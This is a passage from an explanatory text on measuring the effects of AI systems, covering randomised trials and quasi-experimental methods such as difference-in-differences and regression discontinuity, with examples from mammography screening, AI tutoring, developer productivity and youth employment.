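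Competition has the opposite effect. Suppose 100 salespeople would close 1,000 deals a month without AI. The company gives half of them an assistant that helps them reach customers first. That half closes 600 deals and the other half closes 400, because the assistant helped the first half win 100 customers who would have bought from the second. The trial shows 12 deals per person with the assistant and 8 without, but the company still has 1,000 deals and would gain nothing by giving the assistant to everyone. Randomising whole sales regions would have avoided the mistake, provided that customers rarely buy across regions.

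Contamination occurs when people in the control group use AI anyway. It is hard to prevent, because most people can open a chatbot on their phones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking actual use with activity logs or screen recordings instead of assuming that people followed their assignment. It also points out that people who know they are in the control group may work harder to prove that they can manage without AI, or become discouraged and work less. Evaluators can rarely hide the assignment from the people using the tool, but they can hide it from the people who grade the results.

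### Being offered the tool and using it

Even without contamination, some people who get an AI tool won't use it. In an invented example, a company offers an assistant to a random half of its 1,000 employees and records how many meet their monthly target.

| | Offered the assistant | Not offered |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 500 | 500 |
| Used an AI assistant | 300 (60%) | 100 (20%) |
| Met their target | 370 (74%) | 350 (70%) |

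The effect of the offer, which trial researchers call the intention-to-treat effect, is 74 − 70 = 4 percentage points. It is the right figure for a manager deciding whether to buy the assistant for similar staff, because some of those staff would not use it either.

The effect of using the assistant is larger. The offer raised use by 60 − 20 = 40 points, so only 40% of employees changed their behaviour because of it, and they must have produced the whole gain. The average effect of the assistant on these employees is therefore 4 / 0.40 = 10 points. The data contain no information about its effect on the 40% who ignored the offer or the 20% who would have used AI anyway.

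Simply comparing users with non-users would be a mistake, because nobody randomised who would use the tool. Suppose the 20% of employees who always use AI are keen, and 90% of them meet their target with or without it. Of those who never use AI, 60% meet their target. Of those whom the offer persuaded to use AI, 80% meet their target with it and 70% without. These rates produce the totals in the table. Across both halves of the company, 340 of the 400 users met their target (85%), as did 380 of the 600 non-users (63%). The gap of 22 points is more than twice the true effect of 10 points on the persuaded employees, because keenness is a confounder that makes people more likely both to use AI and to meet their target.

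The division assumes that the offer puts nobody off using AI and affects results only through use. If the company also trained the employees it offered the assistant to, and the training helped those who never opened the assistant, the 10 points would include some of the benefit of training.

### More cancers found at screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues tested an AI-supported alternative in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). According to Lund University, AI software used a risk score to send each mammogram to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas for them. Randomising individual women made sense because reading one woman's mammogram has little effect on another's result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers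 assigned 53,043 women to the AI-supported method and 52,872 to the usual one, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that screening with AI had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% without AI. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, counting both those and the ones doctors diagnosed later. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

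The more important result for the women is the number of interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a reduction of 12%, or about 82 cancers against 93. The standard error of the difference is about 13 (the square root of 82 + 93), so chance could easily produce a gap of 11. A rough 95% range for the effect of AI runs from a third fewer interval cancers to a fifth more.

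Going by the sensitivity figures, screening caught about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it. AI thus found about 80 more cancers at screening but prevented only about 11 from appearing between screenings, if it prevented any. The others may be cancers that would have appeared later, and finding those early could still help. But some may be cancers that would never have made the women ill, and treating those does harm. Sensitivity alone doesn't show how many are of each kind.

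Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening is not worse than the usual method by more than a margin fixed in advance. AI-supported screening passed that test on interval cancers and reduced the reading workload of radiologists, who are in short supply. Those results are a good reason to adopt it even if the 12% is due to chance. Evidence on breast cancer deaths would take much longer to collect.

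The trial tested risk scores, marks on the image and fewer second readings together, so its results can't separate the benefit of the marks from the harm of single readings.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and Penda Health, randomised clinicians instead of patients. It covered 39,849 visits at 15 of Penda's clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had an AI assistant that reviewed their decisions during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who rated a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among those clinicians. Patients' reports of whether they felt better showed no statistically significant difference between the groups.

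Randomising by clinician rather than by patient suited an assistant that could teach its users, because a clinician who learned from it would apply the lesson to later patients. Clinicians in the two groups could still talk to each other, which would tend to hide some of the benefit. However, the ratings may have overstated the benefit, because the physicians judged written records. If the assistant prompted fuller notes, some of the improvement could be in the notes rather than the care.

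### Two tests of AI tutors

Two trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 found a gain in Sierra Leone and a much smaller one in Tennessee, but "AI tutor" meant something different in each trial.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classes to use Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The teachers planned these lessons, put the students in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. Being assigned to use Gemini raised test scores by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is very uncertain because there were only 48 classes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488.

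Google was testing its own product, but it took some useful precautions. It registered its analysis plan in advance and hired another organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write the tests and score them without knowing which students had used Gemini. Teachers in both groups got the same training, so training cannot explain the gain. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, lists 1,637 students at the final test, 126 fewer than enrolled. This loss is modest, but it could bias the result if weaker students were missing more often from one group than the other.

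Offering Gemini and using it had different estimated effects here too. The estimated effect of the offer was 0.258 standard deviations, and that of reaching the 12 hours the researchers had requested was 0.380. In the chosen classes, 69% of students reached 12 hours, and 0.258 / 0.69 = 0.374, which is close to 0.380. But this division treats a student who used Gemini for 11 hours as if she had gained nothing from it. From the same trial, the researchers also estimated a gain of 0.016 per hour, which gives 12 × 0.016 = 0.19 for 12 hours, half as much. The lower figure is more plausible if learning builds up steadily. The 0.258 is the better guide for a school that wants to know what to expect, because it needs no assumption about hours.

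*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly chosen students used Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial sessions. Being assigned to use them raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and a full year of active participation raised scores by an estimated 0.14 standard deviations.

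In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, chose 0.14 as the number to "anchor on". That is a reasonable estimate of what regular practice could achieve. But some students at a school that buys the product won't practise regularly, so the school should expect something closer to the effect of assignment.

Neither figure isolates the AI's effect, because the students got the tutor and the practice website together. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI. A third group using Khan Academy with the tutor switched off would have shown what the AI added. Nearly all the students (96%) tried the tutor, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and mostly sent bare answers or clicked on suggested prompts. So the trial is good evidence about the effect of making a tutor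 available, but weak evidence about the effect of working with one.

The two results don't contradict each other. In Sierra Leone the teachers decided when and how the class used the tool, while in Tennessee the students could ignore it. The students also differed in age, schooling and what they would have done without AI, so the trials cannot show that the teachers' role caused the difference in results. Testing this would take a single trial that randomly assigned some classes to teacher-led use and others to open access.

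### Developers who thought they were faster

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomised individual tasks to find out whether AI speeds up expert programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Fixing the tasks in advance mattered because AI can inflate other measures of productivity, for example by producing longer code that does the same thing.

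The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would be long, so their mistake was specifically about AI. Some of them reported that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

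The raw difference in time was 34%. By chance, the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder, so the researchers used the developers' forecasts to correct for this. In a sample of screen recordings, developers used no AI on 16.4% of the tasks that allowed it, and the researchers found 3 cases of forbidden use in 54 recordings. If those rates held throughout, allowing AI raised its use by about 78 percentage points, so the 19% slowdown from allowing AI implies a slowdown of around 19 / 0.78 = 24% from using it.

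These results apply to experts working on large projects they knew very well, with the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) started a repeat in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then AI had become more useful, so many developers did not want to do half of their work without it, even for $50 an hour (the first trial paid $150), and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI.

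Suppose, for example, that a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time by 10% on 70 of them and by 60% on the other 30. The average saving is 25%. If she leaves 15 of the 30 tasks where AI helps most out of the experiment, the average saving on the remaining 85 is (70 × 10 + 15 × 60) / 85 ≈ 19%. Tossing a coin to decide which of those 85 tasks use AI still gives a fair comparison among them, but the result understates the average saving across all 100.

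Some developers also abandoned tasks after learning that they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of her no-AI tasks. This is worse because it happens after random assignment and makes the two groups differ by more than chance. Other developers ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

In the repeat, METR estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. METR calls this very weak evidence about the size of the change. It thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks were the ones most likely to benefit. Randomising by developer would stop people from choosing which tasks to include, but METR expects that even more developers would then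 refuse to join.

In METR's latest design, nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly gave people one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 / 4.4). This measures the difference between the two models on one task, and it can't show how either compares with no AI.

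AI can also speed up work that has little value. A programmer may save ten hours on a tool that nobody needs and that she would never have built without AI. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked people about speed and value separately, but their answers are still self-reports, which the 2025 trial gives good reason to distrust.

### More projects but no more papers

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) comes from a larger trial that randomised people. In March 2026 Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not adopted coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, and gave 400 of them two months of its own agent, Claude Code. After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

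Contamination was heavy. For data cleaning, 34% of the 400 people offered Claude Code used AI, compared with 25% of the control group. For analysis, the figures were 42% and 35%. The trial therefore compares people who had Claude Code with people who had whatever AI they found for themselves, and the offer changed the behaviour of only a minority. An effect on papers among that minority could be too small to detect in the whole group. Six months is also a short time to finish a paper.

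Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already adopted coding agents on their own. They produced more research than those who hadn't, but this comparison doesn't show that the agents caused the difference, because researchers who adopt new tools early may be more productive anyway. The trial included only late adopters, who may gain less than enthusiasts do. Its estimate is therefore more trustworthy than the comparison of adopters with non-adopters, but it covers a different group of people.

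### When the system changes during the trial

Unlike a drug, an AI system may change while researchers test it. On 18 November 2025, six weeks into the nine-week trial in Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model raises success by 4 points and the new one by 10. A trial with six weeks of the old model and three of the new one will find an effect of about (6 × 4 + 3 × 10) / 9 = 6 points, which doesn't match the effect of either model.

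*Principles and Guidelines* recommends pinning the version, which means keeping the same model for the whole trial. Google and Fab AI chose not to, because ordinary classrooms use the latest version. Both choices are defensible. Pinning makes the result easier to interpret, but the supplier may soon withdraw the version tested. Without pinning, the trial measures the service customers get, but its result mixes the effects of different versions. Evaluators who don't pin the version can still log it for each case and randomise throughout the trial, so that they can at least compare the AI and control groups before and after an update. The Sierra Leone trial tested students only at the start and the end, so it can't separate the effects of the two models.

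Users may also change, working harder at first because the tool is new or getting better at using it over months. Users in METR's 2025 trial showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with the main coding tool, but results may differ for other tools and longer periods. Recording results week by week can show whether the effect is growing or fading.

The comparison group's use of AI also changes over time. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. A control group told to work as usual in October is therefore using far more AI than one in March, so a later trial of the same tool could find a smaller effect.

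Results therefore go out of date at different speeds. METR's 19% slowdown is still a sound finding about early-2025 tools, but within a year METR thought it no longer described developers' work. The mammography trial finished enrolling women in 2022 and published its main result in 2026. A clinic buying newer software can't assume the same numbers, because an update may change which mammograms go to a single reader. One way to keep results current is to continue randomising after launch. A company that withholds its assistant from a random 2% of requests can estimate the effect of each new version, but those customers go without help that may be useful.

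### Harms too rare for a trial

Trials are poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose a diagnostic AI causes one extra death per 10,000 patients. If a trial uses it on 1,000 patients, there is a 90% chance that no such death occurs (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). As a rule of thumb, if no harm occurs in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 / n, so a trial with no deaths in 1,000 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 deaths per 1,000.

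Detecting an increase in a harm that already occurs is harder still. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in the rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. If the death rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 10,000, that is 7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.00000001, or about 235,000 in each group. The whole mammography trial had 106,000. For harms as rare as this, an evaluator has to combine the trial with reports of individual accidents and with monitoring after launch.

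Small trials can also exaggerate benefits. A trial with few people will reach statistical significance only when luck makes the effect look large, so published significant results from such trials tend to overestimate the effect. This is one reason *Principles and Guidelines* calls for stronger evidence than usual (p < 0.005) for claims of new AI effects.

Some questions can't be answered with a randomised trial. There is only one war with Iran, so a trial can't show whether Maven changes who wins it. Commanders would be unlikely to agree to withhold a targeting system from a random half of their strikes if they thought it protected civilians or crews, and the enemy might change its behaviour in response to both halves. They could still randomise smaller questions, such as which analysts use the software in an exercise, or which already-judged images go to a second analyst without the software's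 suggestions. In ordinary organisations the obstacle is more often timing. By the time someone asks whether the system worked, managers have already chosen which offices got it first, so the evaluator has to work with a rollout order that wasn't random.

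## Learning from a rollout that was not randomised

When a rollout was not randomised, an evaluator can still try to estimate what would have happened without the system. The months before the launch, the offices that got the system late and the cases that narrowly missed it can all serve as comparison groups, though some are much better than others.

### Before against after

The easiest comparison is between results before and after the launch. In an invented example, a helpdesk resolves 60% of requests in January, and the rate rises by one point a month to 65% in June. The company switches on an AI assistant on 1 July, and the monthly rates from July to December are 66, 66, 67, 67, 68 and 68%. The average rises from 62.5% in the first half of the year to 67% in the second, so the manager credits the assistant with the 4.5-point increase.

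But the helpdesk was improving before the assistant arrived. If the rate had gone on rising by a point a month, it would have averaged 68.5% in the second half, 1.5 points higher than it did. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, use a similar hypothetical case to criticise how researchers report deployments. They ask evaluators to publish at least the trend before the launch and any change in the mix of people the system serves.

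The timing of the purchase can also mislead. Suppose a helpdesk gets about 100 complaints in a typical month, but chance alone can move the number to 80 or 120. A manager who buys an assistant after a month with 120 complaints will probably see closer to 100 the next month, a fall of about 17%, even if the assistant does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it makes anything an organisation buys in response to a bad spell look more effective than it is.

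### Users against non-users: the TREWS sepsis alert

Comparing people who used the system with people who didn't avoids these problems, because both groups live through the same months. Its weakness is that people decided for themselves whether to use the system, as the keen employees did in the invented assistant trial.

TREWS, a medical AI system developed at Johns Hopkins University, scans patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. When it sends an alert, a clinician confirms or dismisses it. A well-known 2022 study of 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. The study's weakness is that patients were not randomly assigned to these groups. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a later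 review, reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) after adjustment for differences between the patients. That is a relative reduction of 18.7%, so the two death rates were about 14.3% and 17.6% (3.3 / 0.187 = 17.6).

The researchers described this as an association. One reason for caution, given in Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, is that a patient whose alert waited more than three hours may have had an overwhelmed care team. In an invented example of how much this could matter, prompt confirmation has no effect. Quiet wards confirm 80% of alerts promptly and 12% of their sepsis patients die, while busy wards confirm 40% promptly and 22% die.

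| | Confirmed promptly | Not confirmed promptly |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet wards | 96 of 800 died (12%) | 24 of 200 died (12%) |
| Busy wards | 88 of 400 died (22%) | 132 of 600 died (22%) |
| All patients | 184 of 1,200 died (15.3%) | 156 of 800 died (19.5%) |

The 4.2-point gap comes entirely from how busy the wards are. The TREWS researchers adjusted for many factors, but hospital records rarely show how busy a team was on a given night. The bias could also run the other way if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look worst, because the prompt group then starts out sicker and the study understates the benefit.

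Even if the adjustment were perfect, the comparison would measure only the effect of responding promptly to an alert, because every patient in both groups had one. It can't show how the same patients would have fared in a hospital without TREWS, where doctors would have spotted many of the cases themselves. Some prompt confirmations may have come from doctors who already suspected sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes how closely an alert can track such suspicions. The Epic Sepsis Model, a rival product, reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when researchers limited it to data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% when they limited it to data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

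Later research has not settled how many lives TREWS saves. The same article says "a prospective multisite trial" showed reduced mortality, although the study was not randomised, while *Systems Bioengineering* warns that "residual confounding remains possible". *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only 3 of 11 studies of sepsis alerts measured what happened to real patients. One of the three, a randomised trial of another alert at a single centre in Thailand, found that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the control group. That is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, which is one way TREWS might improve survival, but it doesn't confirm the 18.7% figure.

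### Projecting the old trend

An interrupted time series corrects the before-and-after comparison by using the trend before the launch to estimate what would have happened without the system. The evaluator needs regular measurements from well before the launch and well after it. She fits a line to the earlier measurements, extends it past the launch date and subtracts its values from the later measurements. For the helpdesk, this changes the estimated effect from a gain of 4.5 points to a loss of 1.5.

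The method assumes that the old trend would have continued. The evaluator can check this by pretending that the launch happened earlier. The helpdesk's rates from January to March predict 63, 64 and 65% for April to June, which match the actual rates, so the evaluator finds no effect where there was none. The evaluator can also look at a result that the AI could not have influenced, such as the share of phone calls resolved by staff who had no assistant. If that also stopped improving in July, something other than the AI probably slowed both.

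The projection can pass these checks and still be wrong. A rate that rises a point a month from 65% would reach 100% in three years, so it has to flatten at some point, and it may have done so in July by coincidence. The loss of 1.5 points is therefore doubtful too. The method also attributes to the system the effects of anything else that changed on the same date, so it can't separate the effects of changes made together. And a trend can have causes that don't appear in the data. German aircraft output, for example, rose in 1944 because of programmes planned months earlier.

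### Subtracting the change somewhere else

Difference-in-differences replaces the projected trend with the change in a group that did not get the system:

effect = (after − before, treated) − (after − before, untreated)

In this invented example, a company gives an AI assistant to one of its two offices.

| Requests resolved | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office with the AI | 70% | 82% | +12 points |
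| Office without the AI | 60% | 67% | +7 points |
| Difference between offices | 10 points | 15 points | +5 points |

The first office went from 70 to 82 points and the second from 60 to 67, so the effect is (82 − 70) − (67 − 60) = 5 points. Looking only at the first office would give 12 points, and comparing the two offices only after the launch would give 15, because the first office was already 10 points better. British researchers used the same reasoning when they compared heavily bombed German towns with spared ones.

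The comparison is valid only if both offices would have improved by the same amount without the AI, though they may start at different levels. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can check it for the months after the launch, but an evaluator can plot both offices for a year or two beforehand and see whether the gap between them stayed at about 10 points. If the data points are few or erratic, the plot can look parallel even when the gap was growing.

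The estimated effect also depends on whether improvement is measured in points or percentages. The untreated office improved by 7 points, which is 11.7% of its starting level. If the treated office would have improved by 11.7% without the AI, rather than by 7 points, it would have reached 78.2%, and the estimated effect shrinks from 5 points to 3.8. Trends can't be parallel in both points and percentages when the starting levels differ, so the evaluator should choose a scale before seeing the result, or report both.

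Difference-in-differences fails most seriously when an organisation adopts a system because of changes it already expects. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) studied French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020. The adopters were larger and more productive than other firms, but difference-in-differences can handle such differences in level. After adoption, their employment and sales rose relative to those of other firms. AI may have caused the increase, but a firm that foresees growth has more reason to invest in new technology and would have grown faster anyway.

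### When sites get the system at different times

Many organisations launch a system site by site, so the sites still waiting can serve as the comparison group. Problems arise when the evaluator also uses sites that already have the system for comparison. Suppose two clinics would both have stayed at 70% correct diagnoses without an AI tool, and the tool adds 2 points in its first month and 6 in its second.

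| Correct diagnoses | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (tool from month 2) | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Clinic B (tool from month 3) | 70% | 70% | 72% |

When Clinic A gets the tool in month 2, Clinic B is a valid comparison because it doesn't have the tool yet, and the estimate of (72 − 70) − (70 − 70) = 2 points is correct. When Clinic B gets the tool in month 3, Clinic A already has it and is still improving. Using A as the comparison gives (72 − 70) − (76 − 72) = −2 points, as if the tool had harmed Clinic B. The regression economists used for decades on such data averages the two estimates here and gives an estimated effect of zero, although the tool helped both clinics in every month they had it.

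The error arises whenever the effect grows or fades with time. Randomising the order in which sites get the system doesn't prevent it, because the problem lies in the analysis. Newer methods, such as one that Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham published in 2021, use as the comparison only sites that do not yet have the system or never get it. Once every site has the system, these methods have no comparison left. In month 3 every clinic has the tool, so they cannot estimate Clinic A's 6-point gain. An organisation that wants to learn about long-term effects should let a few sites wait longer than the rest.

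Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a staggered rollout in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). A large business software company began giving its customer-support agents an AI assistant in late 2020. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and agents could edit or ignore them. The company could train only so many people at a time, so agents got access in different months. The study covered about 5,000 agents. It used Sun and Abraham's method to compare how each agent's work changed after they gained access with how work changed among agents who still had no access.

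Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. New and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled ones gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Before agents got access, their productivity had followed a similar trend to that of agents still waiting, which supports the parallel trends assumption. New recruits improve quickly with or without AI, so the researchers also adjusted for how long each agent had been in the job.

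The order was still not random. If team leaders had sent agents for training just as those agents were about to improve for some other reason, the estimate would be too high, and the earlier trends would not reveal it. But this bias is less likely when a training bottleneck determines the timing than when enthusiasm does, because the bottleneck has little to do with how well an agent was about to do.

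When the assistant was out of service, agents who had worked with it for some time were still more productive than they had been before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from it.

### Just above and just below the cut-off

Some systems act only when a score crosses a threshold. Suppose a hospital's alert fires when a patient's risk score reaches 60. Of the patients with an alert, 18% die, compared with 3% of the others, because the alert picks out the sickest. But a patient who scores 59 is nearly the same as one who scores 60, and a slightly different blood pressure reading could have moved either across the threshold.

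A regression discontinuity design compares patients just below and just above the score that triggers the alert, here 60. Among patients scoring 57 to 59, 48 of 400 die (12%), and among those scoring 60 to 62, 36 of 400 die (9%), so the alert seems to prevent 3 deaths per 100 patients. The patients above the line are a little sicker, so the true benefit is probably somewhat larger. To correct for this, analysts fit a line to the results on each side and measure the jump between the two lines at exactly 60.

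The design assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off. The evaluator can check whether age, diagnosis and earlier illnesses are similar on both sides, and whether unusually many cases fall just above it. An excess there would suggest that nurses had repeated a measurement until the alert fired. The comparison is also invalid if the hospital uses the same score of 60 for another purpose, such as moving patients to a better-staffed ward.

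The design uses only cases near the threshold, so it needs a lot of data. In the example, the standard error of the 3-point difference is about 2.2 points, so even 800 patients are too few to rule out that the alert does nothing. The result is also weak evidence about how the alert affects a patient who scores 95. It would be very useful to a hospital deciding whether to lower its threshold to 55, but not to one deciding whether to buy the alert.

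Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin used a cut-off to study the bombing of South Vietnam in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018). American planners tended to bomb hamlets that the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, already controlled or threatened. A simple comparison would therefore show more insurgents in the bombed hamlets, even if the bombing had driven some away.

The US military rated the security of each hamlet with a computer program that combined the answers to 169 questions into a score from 1 to 5. The program rounded the score to a whole number before printing it, and planners considered the rounded rating, among other things, when they allocated air strikes. Two almost equally secure hamlets could therefore get different ratings, such as a 2 for a score of 2.49 and a 3 for a score of 2.51. Dell and Querubin rebuilt the unrounded scores from the surviving data and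 found that hamlets just below a rounding threshold received more bombs than those just above it.

They then compared later outcomes in the two groups. Bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government and reduced civic life outside the communist movement. The rating influenced the planners' decisions but did not determine them, so the researchers divided the difference in outcomes by the difference in bombing, just as a trial divides the effect of an offer on outcomes by its effect on use.

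The finding applies to hamlets near a threshold, where planners were in some doubt, and can't show what bombing did in places the insurgents firmly held. If commanders also used the rounded rating to send troops or aid, the difference would include the effects of those decisions. The design is still closer to a lottery than anything else in the records of an air campaign, because nobody on the ground could control how a computer rounded 2.49. Software that ranks targets or patients by score today could support the same analysis if the organisation stores the unrounded score and follows up the cases just below the threshold.

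### Is AI taking young people's jobs?

Researchers can't randomise an economy to study how AI affects employment, so they rely on these designs, and their results appear to disagree. Most studies compare occupations by "AI exposure", meaning how many of a job's tasks AI could do, whether or not anyone used AI in that job.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, analysed payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month from ADP, a payroll company. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have grown by 10% too, so employment there is 19% below that level:

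1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

This is a difference-in-differences on a percentage scale. It removes the effects of anything that affected young workers equally in all jobs, such as a general slowdown. Workers over 30 in the same exposed occupations showed no comparable gap, which is evidence against causes that affected those occupations as a whole.

Other causes could have affected only young people in exposed jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations and then technology firms, and the gap hardly changed, so a slump in technology hiring does not explain it. They also compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while adjusting for one rival cause after another. The ranges below are calculated from their standard errors.

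| Adjusted for | Shortfall at ages 22–25 in the most exposed jobs | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | 6 to 24 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 points | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8.0 points | −3 to 19 |

Interest rates seem to explain little of the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to them is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the data are compatible with no gap.

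It is hard to know whether to adjust for education, which may be a confounder or part of how AI has its effect. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, education is a confounder and the smaller figures are better. But AI may replace young graduates because it is good at the knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, adjusting removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figures are better. The payroll records can't settle this, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

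The trends before ChatGPT were not parallel either. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that job vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. They argue that the later fall in employment was the delayed result of that hiring freeze, as firms stopped replacing people who left. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Relative employment of young workers in those occupations rose 13 points above its 2018–2019 level and then fell by 30, which reversed the boom and left it 17 points below that level.

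The freeze in 2022 probably explains how the decline began. It explains 2026 less convincingly, because the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026 on the paper's measure, long after interest rates had peaked. A slower change that mainly affects new entrants fits that pattern better. AI, remote work and disrupted schooling are all candidates.

ADP's clients may also not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a national survey, it was 2.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

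Even if AI caused the whole gap, its size would not equal the number of jobs lost. Suppose 100 young people would have started work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but AI leads 10 of the first group to start in other jobs instead. The groups then have 90 and 110 workers, a gap of 1 − 90/110 ≈ 18%, but nobody is out of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no marked change in how often workers switched between more and less exposed jobs, but graduates whose first job is a less exposed one don't count as switchers. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in their data fell by only about 2%.

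In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, the central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people in France had also fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that, among 21- to 29-year-olds, this hiring fell 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. The 7.5% fall is a rough estimate of the effect of a weak job market alone, which leaves 20.8 points to explain. The gap was much smaller for older workers, which again counts against a shock to whole occupations. The published summary doesn't mention an adjustment for education, so differences in education remain a possible explanation in France.

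The French researchers also compared firms. Those that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment, and fewer people were leaving their jobs. Hiring can fall without reducing employment if departures fall too. A firm of 100 people that used to hire and lose 20 a year, and now hires and loses 15, still has 100 people. Rahmoune (2026), in *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes*, nevertheless ran the headline that AI had "destroyed" 75,000 permanent contracts a year. The study supports a difference in hiring between two kinds of occupation, not the destruction of 75,000 jobs.

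Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a Swedish study that found the main change was in who got jobs rather than how many there were. Job advertisements fell mainly because the economy weakened, but young people were losing ground in AI-related jobs while employment of older workers rose.

The studies therefore conflict less than their headlines do. A weak job market may explain much of young people's difficulty finding work, but it doesn't explain why the American and French gaps are largest for young people in jobs exposed to AI. AI is a plausible cause of part of those gaps, but nobody has measured how large a part.

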